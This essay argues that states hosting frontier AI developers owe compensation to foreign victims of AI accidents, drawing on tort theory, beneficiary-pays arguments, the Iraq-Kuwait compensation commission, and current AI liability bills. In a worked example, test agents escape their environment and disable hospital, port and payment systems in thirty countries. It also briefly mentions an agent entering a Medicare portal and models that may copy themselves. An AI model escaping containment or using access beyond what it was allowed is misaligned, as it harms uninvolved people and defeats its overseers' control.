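In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argued that people have a right to compensation for injuries from "nonreciprocal" risks, meaning risks greater than, and different in kind from, those the victim imposes in return. For example, a pilot endangers the people below, who do nothing to endanger the pilot. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither can recover for a collision unless the other was negligent.

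Fletcher used the principle to explain the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which a landowner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where mills and reservoirs were common and neighbours exposed each other to the same danger.

The principle rests on everyone's right to roughly the same security. Society may still allow an activity that endangers some people more than others, but the activity's benefits do not cancel the victims' claims. If a careful company's tank split along a hidden flaw, the town would be compensated under this principle but not under a due diligence rule. However, the right to recover arises only when the risk injures someone, a condition that Fletcher (1986) repeated in a later note on the article. His principle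 therefore supports strict liability for accidents, but not payment for twenty years of danger without an accident.

Most countries face danger from frontier AI developed abroad but do not endanger others in the same way. Chad, for example, has no frontier AI developer and exposes the United States to no comparable risk. Munthe (1997) describes a similar complaint about a risk to the Baltic region. According to that complaint, Swedes and Danes are free to accept the risk for themselves, but their choice also forces it on the citizens of the other Baltic states.

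Fletcher was writing about disputes between private parties, however, and the party that most obviously creates the risk from an AI model is its developer. An argument that the state should also pay must rest on the state's own role. Slavny (2024) suggests a possible basis in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, which finds no compelling moral reason to treat non-reciprocity as decisive and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who gets the benefits. An AI host state can regulate its developers, while a farmer in Chad can do almost nothing about them, which is a strong reason to hold the state to a high standard of care. Whether the state's benefits add anything to the case is a separate question.

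### Does profit create a debt?

Philosophers use the term "beneficiary-pays principle" for the idea that those who gain from a harm should help to pay for it. Daniel Butt argues that people who innocently benefit from an injustice can owe compensation to its victims. Edward Page has defended a version for climate change, where many of the emitters are dead but their countries are still richer because of the emissions. Christian Barry and David Wiens think that innocent beneficiaries owe something to victims of wrongdoing only when taking and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm.

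Butt, Barry and Wiens write about gains from wrongdoing. Their arguments would fit an AI host state that grew rich by neglecting its duty of due diligence, but they fit much less well if the state took proper care and the industry was lawful.

The solvent spill shows why profit alone does not create a duty to pay. Suppose the spill kills the town's fish, and a fish farm in a third country then sells its own fish at a higher price. The farm has profited from the disaster, but it hardly owes the town compensation. The company with the tanks would owe the town for the damage even if it lost money every year. The company endangered the town and the fish farm did not, and that matters more than which of them made a profit.

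Profit is more useful for deciding how to divide a loss among those who had a part in the activity. The legal scholar Gregory Keating notes in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* that American courts often appeal to fairness when they make a business pay for accidents its activities cause. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000), he argues that tort law should give more attention to the fair division of the burdens and benefits of risky activities. Even Nozick, who was generally suspicious of redistribution, thought it fairest for airlines and their passengers to compensate people whose homes lose value because of aircraft noise.

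Members of the International Law Commission made similar arguments in June 2003, according to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2766th meeting* (2003). Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño said that victims who did not benefit from an activity should bear none of the loss. Husain Al-Baharna wanted to divide losses between the operator and those who "authorized, managed or benefited from the activity". Djamchid Momtaz thought that the state might have to pay when the operator was insolvent or could not be identified. He considered this consistent with sharing losses among those who had benefited in some way.

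Roman Kolodkin asked why a state should pay if it was not the polluter and had broken no rule. He was willing to accept a duty on states to set money aside if someone explained the basis for it. The state's benefit from the industry is part of an answer, because unlike the fish farm, a state that licensed, supervised and taxed an industry is not a bystander. But the members were discussing who should bear a loss after an accident, and their remarks about benefit don't imply that a state owes money merely because an industry is profitable.

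Rodríguez Cedeño's argument is also compatible with treating victims differently if they benefit from the activity. This matters for AI because many of the people it endangers abroad also use it.

### What each side gains from AI

An AI host state gains tax revenue, wages, investment and strategic power. The United States taxes company profits at a federal rate of 21 per cent, but a developer that is spending heavily on new computers may have little profit to tax, so the revenue may arrive years after the danger. The wages are high, but most of the people earning them could have found well-paid work elsewhere, so the gain from AI is only the difference between their current pay and what they would have earned otherwise. Investment in data centres and power supplies creates jobs, though some of it goes abroad, as with OpenAI's planned data centre in Sydney.

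Strategic power may matter most to governments. A state with the best AI models can find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, strengthen its armed forces and influence who gets access to the technology. Unlike the other gains, this one often leaves other states worse off. It also cannot be paid out as compensation.

Foreigners gain mainly as users. Someone who pays $20 a month for a service worth $50 to her is $30 a month better off, and a student who uses a free version gains without paying. Foreign companies can also build their own products on American models. But people who lack a reliable internet connection, or whose language the models handle badly, gain much less and may face the same danger.

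### A worked example

Suppose an AI disaster would cause $10 trillion of losses outside the AI host state. Suppose also that 500 million foreigners use the state's AI services and each gain $40 a year after paying for them, or $20 billion in total. The AI host state gains $60 billion a year, made up of $10 billion in tax, $20 billion in extra wages and $30 billion for its own shareholders. These figures are invented, and they leave out strategic power because nobody can sensibly price it.

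Subtracting the expected foreign loss from the $20 billion that users gain shows whether foreigners as a group come out ahead.

| Annual probability | Expected foreign loss | Foreigners' net result | AI host state's gain after making up any net foreign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | +$19 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | +$10 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 in 200 | $50 billion | −$30 billion | $30 billion |
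| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | −$80 billion | −$20 billion |

The result depends largely on the probability. Foreigners as a group gain if it is below 1 in 500 and lose if it is higher. Above 1 in 125, the AI host state could not fully compensate them even by handing over its whole gain. The activity would then not be worth its risks, and restricting it would be more sensible than arranging payments. People who disagree about the danger of AI can easily differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of this probability, probably much more than they would differ over wages or tax.

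The AI host state's gain has no effect on how much foreigners lose. If the gain were $600 billion, their net loss at a probability of 1 in 200 would still be $30 billion. A larger gain would make it easier for the state to pay, and perhaps more embarrassing to refuse, but would not increase the damage the state had to compensate for.

The table also treats all foreigners as one group, which is hard to justify. Assume that eight billion people live abroad and share the danger equally. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, each faces an expected loss of $1.25 a year. The 500 million users are each still $38.75 ahead, but the other 7.5 billion people are each $1.25 behind, or about $9.4 billion in total. It would be strange to say that a farmer in Chad has been compensated because an office worker in Paris benefits from using a chatbot. If the AI host state had to make up each person's expected loss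 separately, it would owe something at any probability above zero.

Sending each of those people $1.25 would be open to Endörfer's objection. The state could put the $9.4 billion into a fund for future victims each year, but without interest the fund would take more than a thousand years to reach $10 trillion. Spending the money to prevent the disaster would probably do more for them.

### Rival AI powers

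The United States and China both have leading AI developers, and each endangers the other. If the risks are roughly equal, neither has a claim against the other under Fletcher's principle for an accident unless there was negligence. The Liability Convention similarly requires fault when satellites collide, but not when debris falls on people below.

Third countries are in the position of the people on the ground. Suppose that each power's AI industry creates an expected loss of $10 billion a year for the other power and $20 billion a year for the rest of the world. The rivals' claims against each other cancel out, but the rest of the world still faces an expected loss of $40 billion a year and imposes no comparable risk in return. It would be wrong for the rivals to agree that, because they are both in the same race, nobody owes anything.

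Fletcher accepted that careless driving might be reciprocal among careless drivers, so under his principle two equally reckless AI powers might owe each other nothing. That seems fair enough between the two governments, which could both have chosen to be more careful, but less fair to their citizens. Fletcher's drivers all chose to drive, but a Chinese farmer who has nothing to do with AI endangers no one in Ohio, so his government's recklessness is a poor reason to refuse him compensation.

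Each rival might also say that competition with the other forced it to take risks. Fletcher allowed compulsion as an excuse and gave the example of a New York cab driver whom a court excused after he jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, leaving it to run on near a crowd of pedestrians. A government that has years to regulate its companies or negotiate with its rival has a much weaker excuse than the driver had. In Fletcher's view, even a good excuse would not cancel the victims' right to recover. He thought people injured by an excused one-sided risk might deserve priority in a social insurance scheme, which would be a reason for the rivals to finance a joint fund for third countries.

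The argument from profit is also much weaker between rival countries. Each gains from its own industry, so neither country as a whole bears risk without benefit.

### Foreign investors

Suppose that foreigners own a quarter of the developers' shares and gain $10 billion a year, on top of the $60 billion that the AI host state gains. If profit alone created a duty, and everyone paid in proportion to their gains, these investors would owe a seventh of the bill. At a probability of 1 in 200, the net foreign loss is $30 billion, so they would owe about $4.3 billion. Foreign companies that supply the chips would also owe something, as would a Norwegian saver whose pension fund holds a few of the shares.

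There is some reason to ask the saver to contribute, since she gained from the danger. But she could not have made the models safer, and she may not know that she owns the shares. Her government in Norway may tax her pension, but it also has no power to inspect an American developer or stop it from releasing a model. Similarly, investors in several places shared the profits from the Bhopal plant, but few of them had any control over it.

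The simplest way to make foreign investors contribute is to charge the developer before it pays dividends. Every shareholder then bears part of the cost, wherever they live, and there is no need to bill a foreign state such as Norway. If the AI host state pays out of general taxation instead, the foreign investors keep all their profits.

However, the investors' $10 billion should not count as a benefit to the foreigners at risk. Dividends paid to savers in Oslo do not help the farmer in Chad. If an AI host state subtracted those dividends from what it owed the farmer, it would be using one foreigner's gain to cancel another's claim.

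## Whether citizens should bear the cost

A state pays compensation with its citizens' money. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states duties*, separates the costs that are a direct means of meeting a state's duty from those that follow as a side effect. A new tax would be a direct means, while going without a clinic that the government can no longer afford to build would be a side effect. Both kinds of cost fall on people under the state's authority.

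Suppose the upstream state owes the town the $70 million that the company cannot pay, because state inspectors were careless about the solvent tanks. If the state has five million taxpayers, the average bill is $14. Those who pay include a woman who campaigned against the tanks and a pensioner at the other end of the country who had never heard of them. If the government borrows the money and repays it over thirty years, people who were children at the time will pay as well.

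It is hard to see how the pensioner is to blame for the spill. But she may still owe a share of the cost.

### Miller's mob and Miller's firm

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the political philosopher David Miller distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. People have outcome responsibility when the gains and losses from their actions are properly theirs to bear, and remedial responsibility when it falls to them to put a bad situation right. A person can have either without being to blame. *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models* (Steinhoff, 2014) quotes an example from Miller in which someone damages a stranger's car while rushing another person to hospital. The driver did nothing wrong but may still owe the owner for the damage.

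People who did not produce the harm can also bear remedial responsibility. In a thesis on Miller, Dzah lists six connections that can ground it: causing the harm, moral responsibility for it, outcome responsibility, benefiting, being able to help, and belonging to the same community. A rich state that hosts AI developers would be able to help even if those developers had caused only part of the damage.

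Miller uses two models to explain how individuals can share responsibility for what their group does. The first is the like-minded group. In a mob rampaging through a neighbourhood, some people smash windows while others only run alongside and cheer. Miller holds the whole mob liable for the repairs, in equal shares, because it may be impossible to say how much damage each person did. He applies the same idea to whites in the American South after the Civil War, who sustained a climate of opinion in which others attacked black people.

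Steinhoff objects that not knowing who did what cannot make everyone responsible. He adds that a test based on sustaining a climate of opinion would also hold civil rights protesters responsible when their marches provoked the Ku Klux Klan. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that the like-minded group model becomes less plausible as the group grows, because the shared attitude becomes too vague to have caused anything. This seems right for AI. Some citizens of an AI host state are proud of its lead in the technology and others are afraid of it, and being proud does not cause the release of an AI system. The like-minded group model fits a team of executives who push through an unsafe release much better than it fits a country.

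Miller's second model, the cooperative practice, is more useful here. In his example, the employees who control a firm vote to keep a cheap manufacturing process that puts chemicals in a river. Miller thinks the outvoted minority must share the cost of the clean-up, because they earn their living from the firm and had a fair chance to influence the decision. He does not think they generally deserve blame. He compares them to voters who lose an election and must accept the result, unless it is extremely morally offensive.

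Steinhoff offers two counterexamples. In the first, a taxi passenger gives directions to the driver, who is then distracted and hits a pedestrian. In the second, a man belongs to a social club whose members go drinking together, and one of them starts a fight every third night. The man votes to expel that member but is outvoted. Both the passenger and the man benefit from a shared activity and have some say in it, yet Steinhoff thinks neither owes the victims anything.

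The taxi example is convincing because the passenger could not control the driver's attention. The club example is less convincing because the members keep going to bars with a man they know will start fights, so they may owe his victims something. A state that keeps letting a developer run dangerous tests after several accidents is much like the club, while a state that regulated its developers carefully and was unlucky is closer to the passenger.

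The comparison between a firm and a country has limits, as Ulaş also argues. An employee who dislikes the vote can change jobs more easily than a citizen can emigrate. Citizens seldom vote on AI policy separately from other issues, and children do not vote at all. Miller's example of the firm therefore supports charging adults who share in the benefits and had a real say, but it gives little reason to charge a child or someone who gained nothing.

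### Authorising a state and taking part in it

Anna Stilz, an American political theorist, bases citizens' liability on authorisation. People need a common authority to define and protect their rights, and a democratic state that does this acts in the name of all its citizens, including those who voted against the government. They therefore share responsibility for repairing the harm it does, though they do not necessarily share the guilt. The woman who campaigned against the tanks might have to pay because she relies on the state's courts and police as much as her opponents do.

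*Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) argues that Stilz's account works only for state actions that are unjustified but excusable, that hardly any real cases qualify, and that her own main example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, does not. Lax regulation of AI might qualify more easily than a war, since a government that underestimates a new danger has some excuse, though much less if it ignored clear warnings. On this reading, the case for charging citizens would be weaker the worse their government behaved, which would be bad for the victims.

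*Citizenship as strict liability* (2022) explains that Avia Pasternak thinks a state may pass the cost of redress to citizens only if they intend to play their part in maintaining its institutions. Most people never chose their citizenship, but it can still create obligations if they do not see it as alien or forced on them. In EUROPP's *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (2021), Pasternak points to surveys in which most citizens of democracies treat membership of their state as an important part of their identity. An American who votes and thinks of herself as American could therefore owe a share of the cost of an AI accident, even if she has never used a chatbot.

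This is a more realistic basis for liability than a vote on AI that never took place, but it is hard to turn into a tax. Collins, in *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, begins with the excuses people give when foreigners hold them responsible for their country's actions: they protested, they are politically repressed, or they were not yet born. A tax office cannot check whether someone feels alienated from the state, and many people would claim to if it saved them money.

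In *Not In Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith asks whether the state is a collective agent and whether ordinary citizens are members of it. If both were true, citizens of a democracy would share the blame for what the state does. She concludes that individual citizens are not culpable but that people who work in public services are.

Her conclusion about citizens fits the regulation of AI well. An agency's officials decide whether to read a developer's incident report or follow it up, and a voter in Ohio has no part in that decision. But a cook in a state school has no more influence over the agency than a cook in a restaurant, so a state employee's blame should depend on what she could have done, not on who pays her salary.

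### Owing a share without being at fault

If Lawford-Smith is right, no ordinary taxpayer deserves blame for the solvent spill. Charging taxpayers could still be justified, because people often owe money for things that were not their fault. For example, they pay interest on debts that earlier governments ran up, including governments they voted against.

The loss has already happened, and if taxpayers do not bear it, the townspeople will. Neither group is to blame, but a fish farmer may lose his business, while the pensioner loses $14.

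Spreading the cost so that each person pays little does not by itself explain why the upstream state's taxpayers should pay rather than everyone else, since spreading it over every rich country would reduce each share to a few cents. The upstream taxpayers need some further connection to the harm. One is that their institutions licensed the tanks and failed to inspect them, and they are the people who can change those institutions. Another is that they benefit from living in a state that others trust to meet its obligations, since a state whose debts disappeared after each election would struggle to borrow money or sign treaties.

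The benefits that citizens get from the state seem enough to justify a modest charge without any finding of guilt. This argument is weaker for people who get little from the state, and it does not justify ruining anyone. A bill of $14,000 each would leave many taxpayers worse off than some of the victims. Each citizen's share should therefore depend on their ability to pay, and a very large debt may have to be spread over decades or remain partly unpaid.

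### Iraq's payments for the invasion of Kuwait

Iraq paid compensation for its invasion and occupation of Kuwait in 1990–91. The case involved a war rather than an industrial accident, and Iraq had clearly acted unlawfully, but the cost fell on people who had never been able to vote Saddam Hussein out, and later on their children.

The UN Security Council affirmed Iraq's liability in 1991 and created the United Nations Compensation Commission to assess claims and pay them from a share of Iraq's oil export revenue. Gaffey (2022), in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*, reports that the Commission received about 2.7 million claims totalling $352 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion, about 15 per cent of the amount claimed, to roughly 1.5 million claimants, and made the last payment in January 2022.

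| Period | Share of oil export revenue for compensation |
|---|---|
| From 1991 | Up to 30 per cent |
| From 2000 | 25 per cent |
| From 2003 | 5 per cent |
| End of 2014 to end of 2017 | Payments postponed |
| 2018 | 0.5 per cent |
| 2019 | 1.5 per cent |
| From 2020 | 3 per cent |

The Council made the reduction in 2000 to help meet the humanitarian needs of the Iraqi people, which suggests that ordinary Iraqis had been bearing much of the cost. After the American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, the Council cut the rate again but made the new rate binding on future Iraqi governments unless they and the Commission's governing body agreed otherwise. The later postponement came while Iraq was fighting the Islamic State.

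The Commission had made a little over $17 billion available by the 2003 cut, so Iraq paid roughly two-thirds of the money after the dictatorship had fallen. At the meeting that ended the Commission's mandate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *The situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (2022), Kuwait's representative praised Iraq for accepting responsibility for what its "previous regime" had done.

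Miller's analogy with a firm gives no basis for charging ordinary Iraqis for the invasion of Kuwait, because they had no fair chance to influence it. Stilz's account gives none either, since a dictatorship does not act with its subjects' democratic authority. Although elections after 2003 could authorise a new government, they could hardly authorise the earlier invasion. Lawford-Smith's view would blame those who served the regime, which leaves open whether compensation should come from the public's oil revenue.

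Pasternak (2021) argues most directly that compensation schemes imposed on highly authoritarian states unjustly burden their ordinary citizens, and that the international community should "pierce the veil of the state" and pursue the people who share the blame. Her book, *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, concludes that most citizens of non-democratic states should not pay for their state's wrongs.

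Pursuing the guilty first is clearly better where they have the money. But Saddam Hussein's circle could have covered the $52.4 billion in compensation for the invasion of Kuwait only if they had owned that much in assets that others could find and seize. Without Iraqi public money, people who had fled Kuwait or lost relatives there would have gone largely unpaid, and they had even less to do with the invasion than the Iraqi public did.

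The order in which the Commission paid claims was easier to defend than the total compensation. It paid up to $2,500 to each successful individual claimant in the three most urgent categories before it paid anyone else, and by the end of 1996 it had fully paid the claims for death and serious injury in those categories. But companies, governments and international organisations received about 78 per cent of the money. It is much harder to justify taking money from poor Iraqis to compensate an oil company than to compensate a family whose father was killed. A fairer scheme might have paid the individuals in full and given the large claimants less.

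Charging Iraq a share of its revenue was sensible because it paid less when it earned less. The Commission never paid interest on its awards, so the long delays reduced their value to claimants.

### Dividing the bill in an AI host state

Suppose an AI accident causes $100 billion of harm abroad and the AI host state owes full compensation because it regulated carelessly. The state has 200 million taxpayers, and the developer can pay $30 billion before it goes bankrupt. Suppose also that half of the country's gains from AI go to shareholders, a third to employees as higher wages, and a sixth to the treasury.

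| Method | Developer | Shareholders across the industry | Employees across the industry | General taxpayers | Average per taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100bn | $500 |
| Shares by benefit | $0 | $50bn | $33bn | $17bn | $83 |
| Developer first, then general taxation | $30bn | $0 | $0 | $70bn | $350 |
| Developer first, then shares by benefit | $30bn | $35bn | $23bn | $12bn | $58 |

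General taxation can fund compensation quickly, and a progressive income tax takes more from those who can afford it. But if taxation is the only source of money, a nurse pays for the accident while the developer's shareholders keep their gains. Relying on taxation alone also removes much of the developer's reason to be careful.

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people would pay in proportion to what they gained from AI, which would spare the nurse most of the cost. In practice, those gains would be hard to measure. An engineer may have made a fortune from AI and a cleaner in the same building almost nothing. Investors who sold their shares before the accident would escape payment, and the remaining shares might be worth very little. A levy on the companies while they were still profitable would avoid many of these problems. However, a government should not set the taxpayers' share too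 low, because the strategic power that AI brings belongs to the state as a whole and does not appear in anyone's wages or dividends.

Recovering money from the developer first is arguably the fairest approach, since the developer had the most control over the accident. The United States does roughly the opposite with launch companies when it covers part of the losses above their insurance. The AI host state could still pay foreign victims before recovering the money, following the American Superfund law, and then divide whatever it cannot recover from the developer between the industry and taxpayers.

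Many citizens might reply that they never wanted their country to develop AI so quickly. Suppose 70 per cent of citizens tell pollsters they want slower development, and the government speeds it up anyway. This would weaken the comparison with Miller's firm, where the dissenters were a minority. Some of the 70 per cent may still have voted for the government, though, because they cared more about other issues. Their opposition would matter less to Stilz's and Pasternak's arguments, because citizens can authorise or maintain a state while disliking one of its policies. It would also support Lawford-Smith's view that ordinary citizens are not to blame.

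A poll showing that many citizens want slower development is a good reason to charge the industry before the public, but not to leave foreign victims unpaid, since they had no vote in that state. The government also could not sensibly exempt everyone who said they wanted slower development from the cost, because that would reward people for giving that answer.

The problem is harder when citizens cannot vote their national government out, as in China, which is also an AI host state. If a state owed only what its citizens could justly bear on Stilz's or Pasternak's account, China might owe less than the United States for the same harm because its government is authoritarian, and the victims would recover less. It is better to keep the state's debt the same and vary who within the state pays it. China could take more from its developers and from officials who ignored the danger, and less from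 a farmer who had no say.

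## What a liability regime for AI host states would contain

No treaty specifically makes an AI host state pay for harm that its developers cause abroad. Such a treaty would have to settle which activities it covers, what triggers payment, who pays first, what financial security that payer must have, what the state pays on top, and which body decides claims. Existing laws and proposals answer some of these questions, but nearly all deal with companies rather than states.

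To compare the answers, suppose a developer is testing agents that repair computer networks. The agents escape the test environment and, over four days, shut down hospital, port and payment systems in thirty countries. The losses come to $20 billion. Three countries lose $3 billion each, seven lose $1 billion each and twenty lose $200 million each. The developer can pay only $5 billion, including insurance.

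### Which activities and losses count

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American state legislatures. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ basic calculations to train a model and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

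A limit based on computing power is easy to check, but it may miss dangerous models that need less of it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that figure. Anthropic has warned that even small models may soon be able to copy themselves.

The bill would let foreigners sue if the developer offered the model in the American state that passed the bill, or if someone used the model from there. But the bill defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States or to that state. If the agents closed a port in Peru, the lost trade might not count, because it is neither property damage nor a disruption of American infrastructure. An international regime would need a definition that covers every member country.

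The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), by contrast, sets no minimum loss and treats software as a product. But only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for work. A patient injured when a hospital's systems failed might have a claim, but the hospital, the port and the bank would not, so the directive would not cover most of the $20 billion.

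A manufacturer is also not liable under the directive if it proves that it never put the product on the EU market or into commercial use there. The developer in the example could probably use this defence because it was only running a test, and so could OpenAI, whose agent was in a test when it entered the Medicare portal. A regime for AI host states should therefore cover training and internal testing as well as release.

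### What victims must prove

The revised directive applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

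These presumptions would help victims of AI agents a good deal. But the manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. EU countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. Unless they do, developers will probably rely on it when an agent does something nobody predicted.

A second European law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under some conditions, presume causation. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) discusses this reason alongside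 American criticism of European AI rules, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Several members of the European Parliament now want to fill the gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient. The Act lets officials question and fine developers, which may prevent accidents, but the fines do not compensate victims such as hospitals.

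*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that American law covers agents acting on their own. Among several proposals in Congress, a bipartisan Senate bill would make developers liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The bill includes criminal as well as civil penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Liability would still depend on fault, so a foreign hospital hacked by an agent would need evidence of what the developer knew or had reason to know.

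The Future of Life Institute's bill would remove that burden. A developer would be liable for catastrophic harm however careful it had been, and could not argue that the model acted on its own. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) mainly argues that victims cannot prove what companies keep secret inside their laboratories. That argument is even stronger for victims in another country. They would still have to show that the developer's model caused the loss, so a regime also needs rules on keeping logs.

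The bill's prospects depend partly on Congress. A US Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Who pays, and with what money

Under the model bill, every frontier AI developer that contributed to the harmful AI model is liable for the full loss, and those that pay can seek contributions from the others. Businesses that only use the model owe nothing under the bill, though other laws may apply to them. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

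Channelling liability to developers puts the cost on the companies with the most money and the most control over training. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that channelling would work as well for AI as for nuclear power, because so many firms adapt and combine models that it is hard to say who should be liable. Making the developer pay victims first is a reasonable answer, but the developer should then be able to recover money from a customer who gave an agent passwords it did not need. The bill allows developers to recover only from one another.

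The bill's larger weakness is that it requires no insurance and creates no fund. The developer in the example would owe $20 billion but pay only $5 billion.

Tran looks at how other dangerous fields have funded compensation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines, including those in war zones and countries with weak courts, without requiring them to prove fault. Nuclear treaties combine the operator's insurance with public money. Tran draws design principles from these schemes but does not propose a specific institution for AI, because rivalry between the leading powers makes agreement difficult.

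The main worry about adding public money is that taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders kept the profits. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, raised a similar objection in September 2026, when he said that the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The EU's directive allows countries to compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers, but preferably not from public revenue.

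A state tier does not have to shield anyone, as long as the state recovers what it can from the developer and charges the industry an annual fee for the remaining risk. Public money is also easier to justify for AI host states than for governments in general. Tran notes that scholars more readily support state-backed schemes where governments take part in the dangerous activity or benefit directly from it.

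A single body should decide all the claims. If victims sued in thirty countries, the first to win could take the developer's $5 billion and leave the rest with nothing. Nuclear treaties usually send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. For AI, that could mean the host state's courts, which foreign victims might not trust. An international commission would be better if it could take claims directly from victims, employ its own technical experts and order both the fund and the state to pay. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the Marshall Islands lacked that last power, and most of its awards for land went unpaid.

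### One accident under three designs

The first design is ordinary state responsibility. If a court has jurisdiction and the thirty governments prove that the AI host state's failure of due diligence caused their losses, the state owes the full $20 billion, though the governments may wait seven years or more, as Costa Rica did. If the state was careful, it owes nothing. If no court has jurisdiction, the state may choose to settle with its most important allies. For example, if it paid the three worst-hit countries half their losses *ex gratia*, they would receive $4.5 billion between them and the other 27 would get nothing.

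Under the second design, the AI host state is absolutely liable, as launching states are for falling satellites. The governments need only prove that the agents came from that state's developer and caused the loss. A decision could take three years or more on the Liability Convention's timetable. The state owes $20 billion, but the award may not bind it. If it settled for about half, as the Soviet Union did over Cosmos 954, the governments would get about $10 billion.

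The treaty would also need a wider definition of damage than the one in the Liability Convention, which covers injuries and property but does not mention lost trade. Since the state pays, the developer has little reason to be careful unless the state recovers the money from it.

In the third design, the developer is strictly liable and must carry $3 billion of insurance. An industry fund provides up to $5 billion more, and the AI host state guarantees up to a further $12 billion.

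| Source | Payment | Loss still unpaid | Assumed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's insurer | $3bn | $17bn | From the third month |
| Industry fund | $5bn | $12bn | First and second years |
| AI host state | $12bn | $0 | Second and third years |

The developer has another $2 billion in assets, which the state later recovers, so the accident costs the state $10 billion in the end. Without the state's guarantee, the victims would get $8 billion from the insurer and the fund, and perhaps the developer's $2 billion after its bankruptcy.

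| Design and outcome | Total paid | Country that lost $200m gets | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility, no court | $4.5bn | $0 | Depends on diplomacy |
| State responsibility, breach proved in court | $20bn | $200m | 7 years or more |
| Absolute liability, settled for half | $10bn | $100m | About 3 years |
| Absolute liability, award paid in full | $20bn | $200m | 3 to 4 years |
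| Operator, fund and state tier | $20bn | $200m | First money within months, the rest within 3 years |

The table leaves out ordinary lawsuits against the developer under the first two designs, which could bring in no more than $5 billion.

The third design seems clearly best for the smaller countries, because it doesn't require them to prove that the state was careless or to have influence over its government. It also leaves the developer with a reason to take care. But it works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover and the state honours its guarantee, and the same tiers would cover only about a tenth of a larger loss of $200 billion. A claim for a failure of due diligence should therefore remain available for whatever the tiers do not pay.

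### Getting a state into court and making it pay

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about the contra rebels. The People's Republic of China has never given a general acceptance. Either could still consent to a particular case or join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, but a government has little reason to consent after an accident that might cost it $20 billion. A new treaty would have to secure consent in advance and keep it binding, even after a state withdraws, for accidents that happened before the withdrawal.

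Victims could try to sue the AI host state in their own courts, but sovereign immunity generally protects a state from being sued in another country. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany. Many countries make exceptions for a foreign state's commercial dealings and for some injuries it causes on their territory, but regulating a developer is not a commercial activity. The injury exception in a 2004 UN convention also requires the person who acted to have been in the country at the time, so it would not cover an official in Washington who ignored a warning about agents that then caused harm in Peru.

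Suing in American courts would not be much easier. The United States allows some negligence claims against itself, but not those that arise in a foreign country or challenge officials' policy choices.

State immunity does not protect a private developer, so victims can sue it and try to have the judgment enforced where its assets are. That is another reason to make the developer and its insurer pay first.

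A state that wins at the International Court of Justice may not collect compensation. It can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States, China and the other three permanent members can each veto a resolution. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it. The Council made Iraq pay compensation for invading Kuwait, but only because the permanent members agreed.

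A treaty can reduce the need for enforcement, although it cannot abolish the veto. AI host states could place part of their guarantee with a trustee abroad before any accident. If a state refused to pay the rest, the other members could restrict its developers' access to their markets.

### Objections

Full liability could slow innovation by stopping some AI products that are worth their risk. If the example accident has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $400 million a year. A product that cannot cover that cost may well not be worth the danger, but some would be, because users often gain more from AI than they pay for it. This is a good reason to share the cost between developers and a state tier, but a weak reason to leave it with foreign hospitals.

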